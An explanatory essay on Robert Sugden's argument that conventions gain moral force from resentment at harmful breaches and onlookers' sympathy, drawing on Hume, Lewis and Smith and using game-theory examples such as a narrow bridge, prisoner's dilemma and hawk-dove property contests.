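# How conventions acquire moral force: Robert Sugden's argument from expectation and resentment

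## Conventions, expectations and the question of obligation

A convention is a pattern of behaviour that almost everyone in a population follows in some recurrent situation because they expect others to follow it, and a different pattern could have worked as well. Driving on the left in Britain is a convention, and so is using one language rather than another. People also tend to think that others ought to keep to their conventions, and philosophers since David Hume have tried to explain why. Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia who works in Hume's tradition, argues that the sense of obligation comes from the resentment people feel when someone breaks a convention. The breach harms a person who had good grounds to expect conformity, and onlookers share that person's anger.

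In *Normative expectations*, an essay first published in 1998, Sugden (2012) describes a bridge on his road to work that is too narrow for two vehicles to pass. The highway authority has put up no priority signs. Once one vehicle is crossing, any number behind it will follow, and traffic on the far side waits for a gap. When two cars approach from opposite ends with clear road between them, the one nearer to the bridge keeps its speed and the other slows down. Sugden calls this the first-on rule. He thinks it is enforced mainly by the fact that two drivers who meet in the middle both suffer, whichever of them reverses. So each driver does best to give way if they expect the other to keep going, and to keep going if they expect the other to give way.

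Suppose that a driver who is clearly farther from the bridge accelerates and crosses first. The nearer driver has to brake and loses perhaps half a minute. He is much angrier than he would be if a flock of sheep had held him up for as long, and he thinks the other driver ought not to have done it. Yet Parliament passed no law about this bridge, and neither driver promised the other anything. Giving priority to traffic from one particular side, as signs at such bridges commonly do, would also have worked. The question is where the "ought" comes from.

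### Games and equilibria

Most of the literature on this question uses the vocabulary of game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game has players, a set of strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff is a number that stands for how much the player likes the result. Take two drivers who approach each other on a road that has no rule:

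| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **You keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other driver's. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. If you both keep left, either of you would drop from 1 to 0 by switching sides alone, so "both left" is an equilibrium. "Both right" is another, for the same reason, and nothing in the table favours either. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has the same numbers for two people who want to have dinner together and don't mind which of two restaurants they go to.) Everyone in an equilibrium might still do better if several people changed strategy at once.

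What you should do depends on what you expect others to do. With these payoffs, you should keep left if you are more than 50 per cent confident that the other driver will. The threshold can be much higher in other games. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis describes a game in which a player who takes the first option gains 3 if the other player also takes it and loses 26 otherwise. The alternative yields 1 if both players take it and 0 if only one does. The first option is worth trying only if you are more than 90 per cent confident that the other player will take it too.

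At the bridge the drivers' interests diverge a little, since each would rather go first. The same is true when a telephone call is cut off. One person has to ring back and pay, but if both ring, both get a busy signal. Lewis reports that local calls in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut out without warning after three minutes. Residents soon adopted the convention that the original caller rang back while the other person waited, and it lasted for a decade or so, until the cutoff ended. It would have worked almost as well for the person called, or the older of the two, to ring back, and each person's small preference for not paying mattered far less than getting reconnected.

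### Lewis's definition and the three conditions

Lewis's *Convention* is still the usual starting point. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account, together with the work that followed it, as arguably the received view in philosophy. In Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem. Such a problem has at least two workable solutions, and people's interests in it mostly coincide. Lewis then adds that all this is common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He also softens "everyone" to "almost everyone" in the final version, which Verbeek (2008) reproduces in *Conventions and Moral Norms*. In that version, almost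 everyone conforms and expects conformity, and almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone does. The same preference would have held for some rival regularity if that one had caught on instead.

People never need to agree to keep left. They notice that others have kept left, expect them to continue, and so keep left themselves, which gives everyone else another reason to expect the same. Lewis does not think the police make much difference. Fines give a driver an additional reason to keep to the usual side, but if he expected all the other cars to be on the opposite side, he would drive there too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol".

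Lewis's preference that "any one more person" should conform covers both one's own conduct and other people's. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) separates these two preferences and adds a further condition that he finds in Hume.

The *own-conformity condition* holds if each person prefers to conform when the others do. For example, every British driver prefers to keep left when the rest keep left. This condition, together with the expectation that the others will conform, means that the regularity is an equilibrium.

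Under the *others'-conformity condition*, each person who conforms prefers that every other person conform too. For example, a driver who keeps left would rather use a road where everyone else keeps left than one where a single other driver does not, because they might meet that driver.

The *mutual-advantage condition* is that everyone prefers general conformity to having no rule at all. Every driver, for example, would rather have everyone keep left than have no rule to prevent collisions. Sugden admits that "no rule at all" is hard to define, and he leaves the difficulty aside. Peter Vanderschraaf, the philosopher whose book he is discussing, takes it to mean a situation in which people try to gain at one another's expense without any restraint.

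On the road all three conditions hold at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but elsewhere some can hold without the others. Lewis imagines a circle of nasty people who like to dress as the majority does and also like to have a few oddly dressed guests to sneer at. Each of them wants to conform, so the own-conformity condition holds, but they do not want everyone else to conform, and for that reason Lewis refuses to call their dress code a convention. Taxes, if nobody enforced them, would fail the own-conformity condition. Everyone may prefer a world in which all pay to one in which nobody does, and every payer would like the others to pay, but each would still gain by keeping his own money. Or suppose that the larger vehicle always went first at the narrow bridge. Once the driver of the smallest car in the district has stopped for a lorry, he wants its driver to go ahead rather than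 stop too. But whether he is better off with this rule than with none depends on how often he would have crossed first without it.

Sugden distinguishes the last two conditions by standpoint. Mutual advantage is judged from outside the rule, by someone who considers that it might not have existed. Others'-conformity is judged from inside, by someone who takes the rule for granted and has another driver coming towards him. He thinks the outside view better explains how conventions begin, as tacit agreements in small societies, and the inside view better explains why people in large societies feel bound by conventions already in place. That seems right about the bridge, at least, because the driver who brakes is not comparing the first-on rule with anarchy.

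### Two kinds of expectation

"I expect you to give way" can be a forecast or a demand. An *empirical expectation* is a belief about what others will do. A *normative expectation* is a belief that others ought to do something, or that they think one ought to do it. A driver new to the district has neither expectation about the bridge. After a month of crossings, he has a well-grounded empirical expectation that the farther car will slow down. If he is like the other drivers, he soon has the normative expectation too.

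Expectation and obligation can each exist without the other. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) imagines that everybody believes the stock market will crash within a month. They all sell, and their selling causes the crash they expected. Much as in a convention, the expectations produce the conduct that confirms them, but nobody thinks the investors had a duty to sell. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, describes the opposite case of a social circle in which people are supposed to send a thank-you note after a dinner party but hardly anyone does. She offers it as an objection to Lewis, whose definition of convention requires that people mostly conform.

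Lewis's definition contains only empirical expectations and preferences. He also argued that conventions tend to become norms, but any account of obligation that starts from his definition has to add something to it. Bicchieri, writing about social norms in general, attributes the sense of obligation to an ingrained human tendency to conclude that whatever is usual must be right. This is a fair description, but it does not explain why people moralise the first-on rule and not many of their neighbours' other reliable habits.

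### Hume's problem with justice

In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume supposes that somebody has lent him money and now wants it back, and he asks what motive he has to repay it. A civilised person will answer that honesty requires it. Hume thinks this is a perfectly good answer for such a person, but that it cannot be the original motive. In his view an action is virtuous only because of the motive behind it, so it would be circular to say that the wish to act virtuously is what first made repayment virtuous. The care of children does not raise this difficulty, because parents love their children before anyone tells them that they should.

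Hume finds no natural motive of this sort for repaying a loan. Unrestrained self-love leads to theft. Regard for the public interest can't be the motive, because the debt is just as binding even if the loan was secret and the public has no stake in it, and because people who pay their creditors seldom think about the public. Kindness to the lender can't explain repayment when the lender is an enemy or a miser, or when the debtor's own family is in need. Hume concludes that the sense of justice is artificial and comes from education and human conventions. He uses "justice" fairly narrowly, to mean the rules that secure stable possession, the transfer of property by consent, and the keeping of promises.

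In the opening sentence of *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume separates the question of how people come to establish rules of justice from the question of why they see moral beauty in keeping them and deformity in breaking them.

Hume explains how the rules arise without appealing to morality. Goods are scarce and easy to carry off, and people are generous mainly to their families and friends. Each person notices that it is in his interest to leave others in possession of their goods, provided that they do the same for him. Once two people have made this plain to each other, both hold back, and Hume is willing to call that an agreement although neither has promised anything. He says that two men rowing a boat coordinate in the same way. The rule of possession grows slowly, as people find out how inconvenient it is to break it, and each such experience makes them more confident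 of what their neighbours will do. Hume adds that their restraint rests only on that expectation. In the terms above, the rule is a regularity that people conform to because they expect others to conform, and it satisfies the own-conformity and mutual-advantage conditions.

Sugden reconstructs Hume's explanation in the *Treatise* of why "we annex the idea of virtue to justice". In a small group, each person can see that his own interest depends on the rules. When a society grows to the size of a nation, that interest is more remote, and people give in to temptation. (Hume maintains that they are still acting against their long-term interest, because each theft weakens the general practice. Sugden finds this surprising, and notes that Hume's later *Enquiries* do not contradict the "sensible knave" who thinks he can profit from an occasional injustice without noticeably damaging the system.)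 The thefts still harm society, because everyone is better off with the rules than without them. An onlooker with nothing at stake shares the victims' uneasiness by sympathy, and so disapproves. Hume holds that all morality depends on our sentiments, so for him this disapproval is what it means to say that people are under an obligation. He therefore attributes the rules themselves to self-interest, and our moral approval of them to "a sympathy with public interest".

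Sugden keeps much of Hume's account, including the order of explanation and the sympathetic onlooker, but he replaces the appeal to the public interest. One pushy driver barely affects the practice of giving way at narrow bridges, and a passer-by can disapprove of him without having any view about the practice's value to the nation. But a particular person at the other end of the bridge had every reason to expect a clear crossing and did not get one. Sugden starts from that person's resentment and rests the sense of obligation on the others'-conformity condition, where Hume relied on mutual advantage.

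Hume distinguishes the question of why people conform to a convention from the question of why they believe that they and others ought to. Whether they really ought to is a third question, easily confused with the other two. At the bridge, a driver may give way only because he fears meeting another car in the middle. That fear doesn't explain his indignation when he watches from the riverbank as somebody else pushes in. Even a complete explanation of his indignation would not show whether it was justified. Bicchieri mentions norms of honour killing, which people have followed and have believed they must follow, but few of her readers will think that this settles what those people should have done.

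Sugden reads the *Treatise* as a work of psychology, and he means his own theory to explain why people believe they ought to follow conventions. He objects that Vanderschraaf follows Plato in asking what justice is and why one should be just, but never asks why people in fact perceive justice as obligatory. On the question of what people really ought to do, Verbeek distinguishes between whether an individual should comply with a norm and whether the norm itself is justified. For example, a driver might well be obliged to give way to the nearer car today, and also be right to ask the highway authority for a sign that gives priority to his own side.

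## Sugden's argument from expectation to obligation

### Lewis's step from convention to norm

Lewis defined convention only in terms of what people do, expect and prefer. He still thought that conventions are a kind of norm, by which he meant a regularity that people believe one ought to conform to. He argued for this in a short passage of *Convention* that Guala calls convoluted in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*.

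The telephone calls that used to cut out in Oberlin illustrate the passage. Suppose you placed the call, so the local convention is that you ring back. Nearly everybody in your position does, and you would rather ring back than leave the conversation unfinished. The other person is waiting for your call, and because she knows the custom and can see that following it suits you, she has good reason to expect that you will ring. You have reason to believe all of this about her. So you have reason to believe that ringing back would satisfy both your own preferences and hers, and that she reasonably expects you to satisfy hers.

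Lewis then adds a premise that does not come from his definition. According to Grimalda's (2001) *A Survey on the Nature, Reasons for Compliance and Emergence of Social Norms*, Lewis holds that we presume, other things being equal, that one ought to do what satisfies one's own preferences and also what satisfies other people's, "especially when they may reasonably expect one to do so". Lewis could think of no equally general reason against conforming. He calls these reasons presumptive because something else may outweigh them. For example, if your kitchen is on fire, you should deal with the fire before you ring back.

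Lewis also describes how people react to somebody who breaks a convention. They can usually infer that he knowingly acted against both his own preferences and their reasonable expectations. They are surprised, and they tend to explain what he did in a way that discredits him. Even people who had no part in the episode react this way.

Guala points out that the "ought" in this argument comes from outside the convention. Part of it is the "ought" of instrumental rationality: you should ring back because you want to finish the conversation. The rest comes from a separate moral rule against damaging other people without a good reason. This seems right, and it limits what Lewis can explain. If someone already thinks it wrong to let down a person who is reasonably relying on him, he can use the convention to work out what he should do in Oberlin. But Lewis's argument doesn't explain why he thinks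 it wrong, and Hume wanted to trace beliefs of this kind back to something that was not yet moral.

### The 1986 version

Sugden first tried to supply the missing explanation in his 1986 book, *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*. Most of the book is about rules that nobody designs. Sugden imagines a large population whose members meet in random pairs, play the same game many times, and gradually switch to strategies that have worked better. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few people who try another strategy do not do well enough for it to spread. Sugden calls an evolutionarily stable strategy a convention when the game has at least two such strategies.

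Grimalda works through one of the games, in which two drivers approach a crossroads. If one keeps up speed and the other slows down, the faster driver gets 3 and the slower one gets 2. Both get 0 if both slow down, and both lose 10 if neither does. When nothing distinguishes one driver from the other, the population settles into a pattern where each driver slows down 80 per cent of the time, because at that point both choices yield 0.4 on average. Both drivers then slow down in 64 per cent of meetings, and neither does in 4 per cent.

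Now a few drivers begin to give way to cars on their left and to keep their speed otherwise. Against everybody else they still average 0.4. But when they meet one another, one always gets 3 and the other 2, an average of 2.5. Other drivers therefore gain by copying them, and the advantage grows as more do. The opposite rule would have spread just as easily if the first few drivers had adopted it. This explains how conformity can become general before anyone believes that people ought to conform. Sugden needs this because his explanation would otherwise assume the morality it sets out to explain.

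The last two chapters, which reappeared in the second edition, are about morality. In *Natural Law*, Sugden (2005) starts with rules like the one at the crossroads, which evolve spontaneously and which people then follow without enforcement. He argues that people also come to regard such rules as binding. In the next chapter, *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, Sugden (2005) argues that a rule is likely to acquire moral force when everyone or almost everyone in the community follows it, and anyone who follows it has an interest in the people he deals with following it too. He notes that with a convention, each person also has an interest in following the rule himself as long as the others do, but he does not list this among the conditions for moral force.

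Sugden states the result as what he calls the principle of co-operation, which Grimalda quotes. Suppose a community plays a game repeatedly, and anyone who follows a certain strategy gains if his opponent follows it too. Then each person has a moral obligation to follow that strategy, provided that everyone else does. Sugden offers this as a description of the moral rules that tend to grow up around conventions, though out of context it looks like moral advice. Someone who thinks the principle is false as ethics could therefore still find that his neighbours' moral beliefs fit it.

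### From a frustrated expectation to a shared "ought"

In *Normative expectations*, the essay with the narrow bridge, Sugden re-examined Lewis's argument. By Grimalda's account, he thought that only one of Lewis's two reasons was crucial: that conforming meets preferences which other people reasonably expect one to satisfy. He also noticed that Lewis had stated this as a general principle about actions, preferences and reasonable expectations, without mentioning conventions. It should therefore apply wherever people rely on a regular pattern of behaviour, whether or not the pattern is a convention. Sugden replaced Lewis's claim that we presume one ought to satisfy such expectations with a claim about how people feel when somebody disappoints them. The argument, including Sugden's 2019 restatement, runs as follows.

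1. Almost everyone in a population follows some regularity.
2. From experience, people come to expect one another to follow it.
3. Each person who follows it prefers that the others follow it too.
4. Somebody deliberately departs from it, and so harms a person who expected him to conform.
5. The victim resents this.
6. Onlookers who follow the regularity themselves sympathise with the victim's resentment.
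7. People in the population therefore believe that one ought to conform.
8. People dislike being resented, which gives them an additional motive to conform.

The argument up to the breach describes a situation, and one can check whether a particular practice fits it. An observer at the bridge could count how often the farther car slows down and ask regular users what they expect and want the other driver to do.

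Resentment requires both a well-grounded expectation and an interest in its being met. If a man who has walked his dog at seven every morning for years goes out at eight today, he upsets a well-grounded expectation, but nobody resents it because nobody is worse off. A newcomer to the district who hopes the other driver will let him go first, against the usual rule, has an interest in this but no grounds for expecting it. If the other driver follows the rule, the newcomer may be annoyed but can hardly feel let down. This partly explains why people moralise the first-on rule and ignore most of their neighbours' other reliable habits. The breach must also be deliberate. The driver would not resent the flock of sheep or a car whose brakes had failed, even though the delay would be just as long.

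Sugden's psychological account begins with resentment, which he treats as a natural feeling that arises when someone's deliberate and harmful action frustrates an expectation that experience had made reasonable. This feeling cannot include a prior belief that the action was wrong, or the explanation would be circular, as some critics say it is. Whether people react this way, and how strongly, is an empirical question.

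Resentment alone would not produce a moral rule. If only the drivers who had to brake were ever angry, there would just be a series of private quarrels at the bridge. Sugden uses Adam Smith's analysis of fellow-feeling in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) to explain how a general attitude develops from these quarrels. Smith thought that an onlooker imagines himself in the sufferer's place and feels a weaker version of the anger or grief he would feel there. Taylor (2019), in *Resentment, Sympathy, and Indignation*, also draws on Enlightenment thinkers to argue that resentment creates solidarity as well as deterring injury.

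Sugden restricts the sympathy to onlookers who follow the regularity themselves. A fisherman under the bridge who drives over it every day knows what the braking driver expected, because he would have expected the same, and he can imagine having to brake himself. A tourist on the bank may notice only two cars and the sound of a horn. This restriction explains how disapproval can be general in a community and absent outside it. Even onlookers who follow the regularity may not always sympathize with the victim, however. If the fisherman learns that the pushy driver was taking a child to hospital, he will probably side with that driver.

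Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus*, describes another example from Sugden's essay. A passenger on a crowded train leaves her seat to go to the toilet, and Sugden, who is standing, does not take it. He explains that she would not be the only one to resent him if he did. The other passengers accept the convention that such seats are not free for the taking, and they would side with her. Someone might put up with one stranger's anger to get a seat on a long journey, but the disapproval of a whole carriage is harder to bear.

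The step from shared resentment to the belief that one ought to conform differs in kind from the others, because here Sugden relies on Hume's view that a moral obligation consists in a sentiment. On this view, to believe that one ought to give way is to be disposed to feel the relevant kind of displeasure at breaches of the first-on rule. Once almost everybody feels this displeasure, there is no further fact about their minds to explain.

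This is a philosophical thesis about what moral belief amounts to, so observing drivers could not establish it. Someone who rejects it can accept everything Sugden says about resentment and sympathy and still say that he has explained only why people get angry together. The argument would then need another empirical claim, that people who regularly share resentment at a certain kind of action come to judge it wrong. That claim is plausible, but it could be tested, and experiments might show that the judgement also depends on other things, such as whether people think the practice fair.

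### Cooperation against self-interest

None of these steps requires that a person gain by conforming. In his 2019 restatement, Sugden says explicitly that general conformity, the general expectation of it and the others'-conformity condition are enough. His premises include neither the own-conformity condition, which both Hume and Lewis built into their accounts of convention, nor the mutual-advantage condition.

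The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in which self-interest and the common interest conflict, shows what this amounts to. Each of two players can cooperate or defect, and these are the payoffs that Guala uses:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get 1 more by defecting. The same is true for the other player, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated. If people play the game once with each partner, general cooperation cannot be a convention in Lewis's sense, because each person would prefer to defect.

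Suppose, though, that nearly everyone in some population already cooperates. Each person has cooperated with many strangers, nearly all of whom cooperated too, and expects the next one to do so. You cooperate with somebody, expecting to get 2, and he defects. He gains 1 by it and you lose 2. You had good grounds for your expectation, you wanted him to conform, and he knew what he was doing. This meets all the conditions that Sugden thinks are needed to provoke resentment, and the other members of the population, who cooperate themselves, can see the matter from your side. So they will come to believe that one ought to cooperate.

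The other player's gain from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma does not lessen your anger and, if anything, is likely to increase it. A tourist who drives on the right in Britain endangers himself as well as you, so your first thought may be that he is a fool or a foreigner. Lewis's onlookers are surprised for a similar reason, because the offender has acted against his own preferences. They would not be puzzled in this way by the defector, since the discreditable explanation for what he did is that he took something at your expense.

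Many everyday cases have this structure. The standing passenger, for example, would be more comfortable in the empty seat. In *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms when nobody is watching* (2015), Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini give the example of a visitor to the United States who knows that diners usually tip 15 per cent. The waiter has already served the meal, so a visitor who will never come back has nothing to gain by tipping. But the waiter reasonably expects the tip and will resent not getting it.

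The argument does not explain how cooperation became general. Self-interest is enough to spread the rule at the crossroads, but in a single prisoner's dilemma it works against cooperation. Anderson considers the suggestion that people learn to cooperate in situations where it benefits everyone and then carry the habit into other situations without reconsidering. She doubts it, because a mere habit would not be sensitive to circumstances, and actual cooperation varies with how far people trust one another, whether they identify with the group, and how much they could lose if others let them down. Sugden's conditions for moral force start from a regularity that already exists, so he does not need to explain how it arose. Still, the fewer regularities of this kind there are, the less his generalisation adds to Lewis.

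Grimalda objects that Sugden changes the meaning of "reasonable expectation" in the course of his argument. When Lewis says that others may reasonably expect me to conform, part of their reason is that they know it is in my interest. Without that reason, they have only precedent to go on. In the prisoner's dilemma, you know that I would gain by defecting, so you can't be quite sure of me. I realise this, which makes disappointing you seem less serious, and if you suspect that I think so, your confidence falls further. A record of cooperation doesn't show why people cooperated, so it cannot make it common knowledge that they want to live up to one another's expectations. Grimalda concludes that expectation is only part of the explanation and that people must also see some public interest in a rule.

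Grimalda's objection does show that a regularity like tipping is more fragile than driving on the left, but it is less damaging to the claim about resentment. People mostly form expectations from what has happened before, and they seldom reason very far about each other's reasoning. A waiter who has received 15 per cent from nearly every table this year has a well-grounded expectation about the next one, even if he has never asked himself what the diners get out of tipping. If they leave nothing, he will be angry. The diners' motives matter mainly to whether they will go on tipping, and so to whether the waiter's expectation will still be well grounded next year.

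### The motivating power of expectations

In the 1986 book, self-interest keeps conventions in place and moral belief grows up around them. By 1998 Sugden thought self-interest was less reliable. Anderson reports that Sugden's essay includes a model of repeated disputes over possessions, in which slight uncertainty about other people's payoffs often leads purely self-interested players to fight over everything. Sugden concluded that such players could not be relied on to sustain conventions of property, and proposed that people's unease at being resented also helps. The moral attitude therefore helps sustain the convention, and the essay's subtitle accordingly refers to "the simultaneous evolution of institutions and norms".

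Anderson explains why feelings would appeal to a theorist who wants to account for norms without assuming them. If people follow a norm because others punish offenders, we need to explain why anyone punishes, since punishing takes time and may start a fight. Perhaps others punish those who fail to punish, but then we need to explain why they do so, and so on without end. Resentment stops this regress because people feel it without deciding to, and feeling it involves almost no effort or risk.

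The assumption that people are averse to being resented is usually called the resentment hypothesis. Sugden's 2000 paper, *The motivating power of expectations*, made it part of the definition of a normative expectation. Andrighetto and colleagues quote him as calling a normative expectation "a special kind of empirical expectation which one person holds about another person's action". It is special because it has some power to motivate the other person to act as expected. This is narrower than the belief that somebody ought to do something. The waiter's expectation of a tip would count as normative in the 2000 sense if it moved diners to leave one, even if neither he nor they had any opinion about what diners ought to do. In his 2019 restatement, Sugden uses "normative expectation" for the perception that conformity is a moral obligation, which is closer to the term's ordinary meaning.

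Such a motive can make an expectation self-sustaining, as the prisoner's dilemma above can illustrate. The numbers and formula that follow are not Sugden's own model, but they broadly match Grimalda's description of the 1998 essay, in which people weigh their own material payoff against a wish to live up to what others expect to receive.

Suppose the other player cooperates and thinks you will cooperate with probability *q*. He then expects a payoff of 2*q*, because he gets 2 if you cooperate and 0 if you don't. If you defect, you gain 1 and he gets 2*q* less than he expected. Let *a* be the weight you give to his shortfall compared with your own gain. You will cooperate if 2*aq* is greater than 1.

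Suppose that *a* is 0.8 for nine people in ten, and 0 for the tenth, who doesn't care what anyone expects. If everybody believes that 90 per cent of people cooperate, then 2*aq* is 1.44 for the nine. They cooperate, the tenth defects, and the belief is correct. But if everybody believes that only half of the population cooperates, 2*aq* is 0.8, and even the nine defect. Soon nobody expects cooperation, and defecting no longer disappoints anyone. The turning point is *q* = 0.625. If people expect less cooperation than this, everyone defects. And if *a* were less than 0.5 for everyone, nobody would cooperate even if everyone were expected to.

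The illustration answers part of Grimalda's worry. An expectation that self-interest does not support can persist among people who care enough about disappointing one another. It survives a little doubt about the other player but not a large loss of confidence. The calculation also shows that the result now depends heavily on *a*, which is a fact about people and might be small. (Economists later built similar models under the name of guilt aversion.) Sympathetic onlookers would strengthen the effect, because a person tempted to defect would have to consider the onlookers' resentment as well as the victim's.

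It is less clear whether the motive works when nobody will find out. If people mind only the experience of being resented, a diner who leaves without tipping, before the waiter notices, has little to fear. Andrighetto and colleagues instead take Sugden's resentment hypothesis to describe an intrinsic motive, which depends on what the other person expected beforehand and not on what he will think of you afterwards. On this reading, the diner may tip simply because the waiter expects it. Grimalda traces the hypothesis to a passage in which Smith says that we are mortified to think that we have "justly merited the blame of those we live with", even if they never blame us. This supports the view that the motive can work in secret, but the word "justly" suggests that Smith meant more than an aversion to other people's anger.

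Anderson thinks Sugden has the order of motives wrong. If he shares the other passengers' feelings, and if those feelings are impartial, he ought to reproach himself for taking the woman's seat just as he would reproach anyone else. He should not need the other passengers' disapproval to stop him. She infers that whatever leads people to condemn a breach can also lead them directly to conform. She holds that fear of condemnation only supplements people's acceptance of the norm, without which the norm would never have become established.

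Her point about self-reproach is a good one, but Sugden can accept most of it. Hume had already suggested that people disapprove of their own breaches because a general rule comes to extend beyond the cases that gave rise to it. Somebody who has often been angry at queue-jumpers will find it hard to jump a queue himself with a clear conscience. In that case resentment of others comes first in the explanation, even if adults follow the rule largely out of conscience. Her claim about how norms become established seems wrong for the crossroads, where drivers adopt the rule to avoid collisions, before anybody accepts it as binding. It is more persuasive about the prisoner's dilemma, where self-interest could not have established the norm.

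Godman, Nagatsu and Salmela also reject Sugden's account of the motive, which they call his fellow-feeling account and trace back to Smith. They argue that people are drawn to cooperate because they expect social rewards, and that this explanation is more basic than Sugden's. If they are right, the diner tips because he looks forward to being on good terms with the waiter. This would change Sugden's account of why people conform, but it would not obviously affect his account of why they condemn those who don't, since the waiter and the people at the next table could be just as angry if the diner didn't tip.

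### Conventions that look arbitrary from outside

Sugden returned to the moral argument in *Afterword* (Sugden, 2005), a long commentary he wrote for the second edition of his book. There he identifies the parts of the book that had remained most controversial. One is his claim that social evolution can favour inefficient conventions. Another is his claim that people who live by a convention of the right kind tend to find it morally binding, even when an outsider can see no moral reason to prefer it to another.

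Sugden stood by both claims. His moral claim is that a convention tends to acquire moral force *for the people who follow it*. He does not claim that an outsider has any reason to respect it.

Sugden's 1986 book set two conditions, that almost everyone follows the rule and that those who follow it want others to do so. His 2019 restatement makes a third explicit, that people generally expect others to conform. This usually makes no difference, because people who live among conformists notice that others conform. But in a town where nearly everyone declares their income honestly and wants others to do the same, while each believes that most of their neighbours cheat, both of the 1986 conditions would hold without the third. A cheat who was discovered would not have disappointed anyone's expectation, so Sugden's mechanism would give the townspeople no cause to resent him. They might well still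 condemn him on other grounds.

The rule that gives priority to cars from the left at the crossroads is arbitrary. Those cars are no more deserving of priority than cars from the right, and the drivers could just as well have settled on the opposite rule, as drivers in another town did. But suppose a driver coming from the left has used this crossroads many times, and the other car has always slowed down. Today one doesn't, and he has to brake hard. He resents it, and the regular drivers behind him agree with him, though in the town with the opposite rule they would have taken the other driver's side.

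## Which rules acquire moral force, and whom they protect

At the crossroads, a driver who breaks the rule makes things worse for the other driver whichever way he breaks it. If he should have given way, they crash, and if he should have gone first, they both wait. Under a property rule, someone who takes your things harms you, but someone who lets you take his does not. Sugden's argument depends on harm, so it should apply only to the first kind of breach. It may also apply less well to people who own very little.

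### Property as a contest

In *Spontaneous Order*, Sugden (1989) describes an unwritten rule about driftwood in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. After a storm, the first person onto a stretch of shore could take whatever he wanted and pile it above the high-tide line. If he put two stones on top of the pile, the wood was his, but he lost his right to it if he had not carried it away after two more high tides. In *Property*, a chapter of his book, Sugden (2005) asks whether such rules could evolve without any system of law, among people who care only about their own interests.

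The simplest of the games that he uses is the hawk–dove game, which biologists devised to study contests between animals. Two people want the same thing, and each can fight for it or yield. Grimalda gives these payoffs:

| | Other person yields | Other person fights |
|---|---|---|
| **You yield** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **You fight** | 2, 0 | −2, −2 |

If both yield, they share the thing. If only one fights, he gets all of it. If both fight, they do each other more damage than the thing is worth.

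Suppose people see no difference between contestants, and everyone fights with probability *h*. You then get 1 − *h* on average if you yield and 2(1 − *h*) − 2*h*, or 2 − 4*h*, if you fight. The two are equal when *h* is 1/3, and either choice then gives you 2/3. If people fought less often than this, fighting would be the better choice and more of them would try it. If they fought more often, yielding would be better. So the population settles where *h* is 1/3, and both people fight in one meeting out of nine.

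Now suppose some people notice who already has the thing, and they fight when they have it and yield when they don't. They still average 2/3 against everybody else, but when they meet one another, the possessor gets 2 and the challenger gets 0. Someone who is the possessor half the time therefore averages 1 in these meetings, and the rule spreads for the same reason as the rule at the crossroads. Once it has spread, nobody gains by breaking it, because a possessor who yields gets 1 instead of 2 and a challenger who fights gets −2 instead of 0.

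People would also average 1 if they all always yielded and shared, so the possession rule's only advantage over universal sharing is that it lasts. In a population of sharers, one person who fought would get 2 in every meeting, and others would copy him.

According to Grimalda, Sugden is confident that people will pick out possession as the difference. Grimalda objects that somebody must have gained possession in the first place, and that people might fight over that too, especially if some land is much better than the rest. The driftwood rule partly answers this, because whoever reached the shore first had possession without fighting for it. But the villagers must also have accepted that being first was what counted, which would usually have suited those who lived nearest the beach.

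### Breaches that harm nobody

Suppose that you follow the possession rule and are the possessor in half of your meetings. Your payoff depends on what kind of person you meet:

| The other person | When you possess | When you challenge | Your average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the rule** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Always fights** | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Always yields** | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

You would much rather meet someone who follows the rule than someone who always fights. But you would most like to meet someone who always yields, because he shares his own things with you and never disputes yours. The possession rule therefore fails the others'-conformity condition. This is why Grimalda places conventions of property outside Lewis's definition, in a wider class of rules that are equilibria but lack the mutual benefit Lewis required.

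Sugden's book nevertheless counts such rules as conventions, and his chapter on natural law includes them when it turns to morality. But his condition for moral force, taken strictly, excludes the possession rule, because it is not in your interest for a possessor to stand firm against you.

The psychology in Sugden's 2019 restatement suggests a solution. People resent deliberate and *harmful* departures from a convention, so the condition need only hold for departures that harm somebody. A challenger who fights leaves the possessor with −2 instead of the 2 he expected. But if the possessor yields, the challenger gets 1 when he expected nothing, so he is unlikely to resent it.

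On this reading, only the half of the rule that tells others to leave a possessor's goods alone acquires moral force. The villagers would have blamed a man who carried off a marked pile of driftwood, but they had no reason to blame the owner if he told a neighbour to help himself. This is close to how people think of ownership, in which an owner may give his property away but everyone else has a duty to leave it alone unless he does. A possessor who gave in to every bully might indirectly harm others by encouraging the bullies to try them too. His neighbours might then resent him, but their complaint would be weaker than an owner's complaint against a thief.

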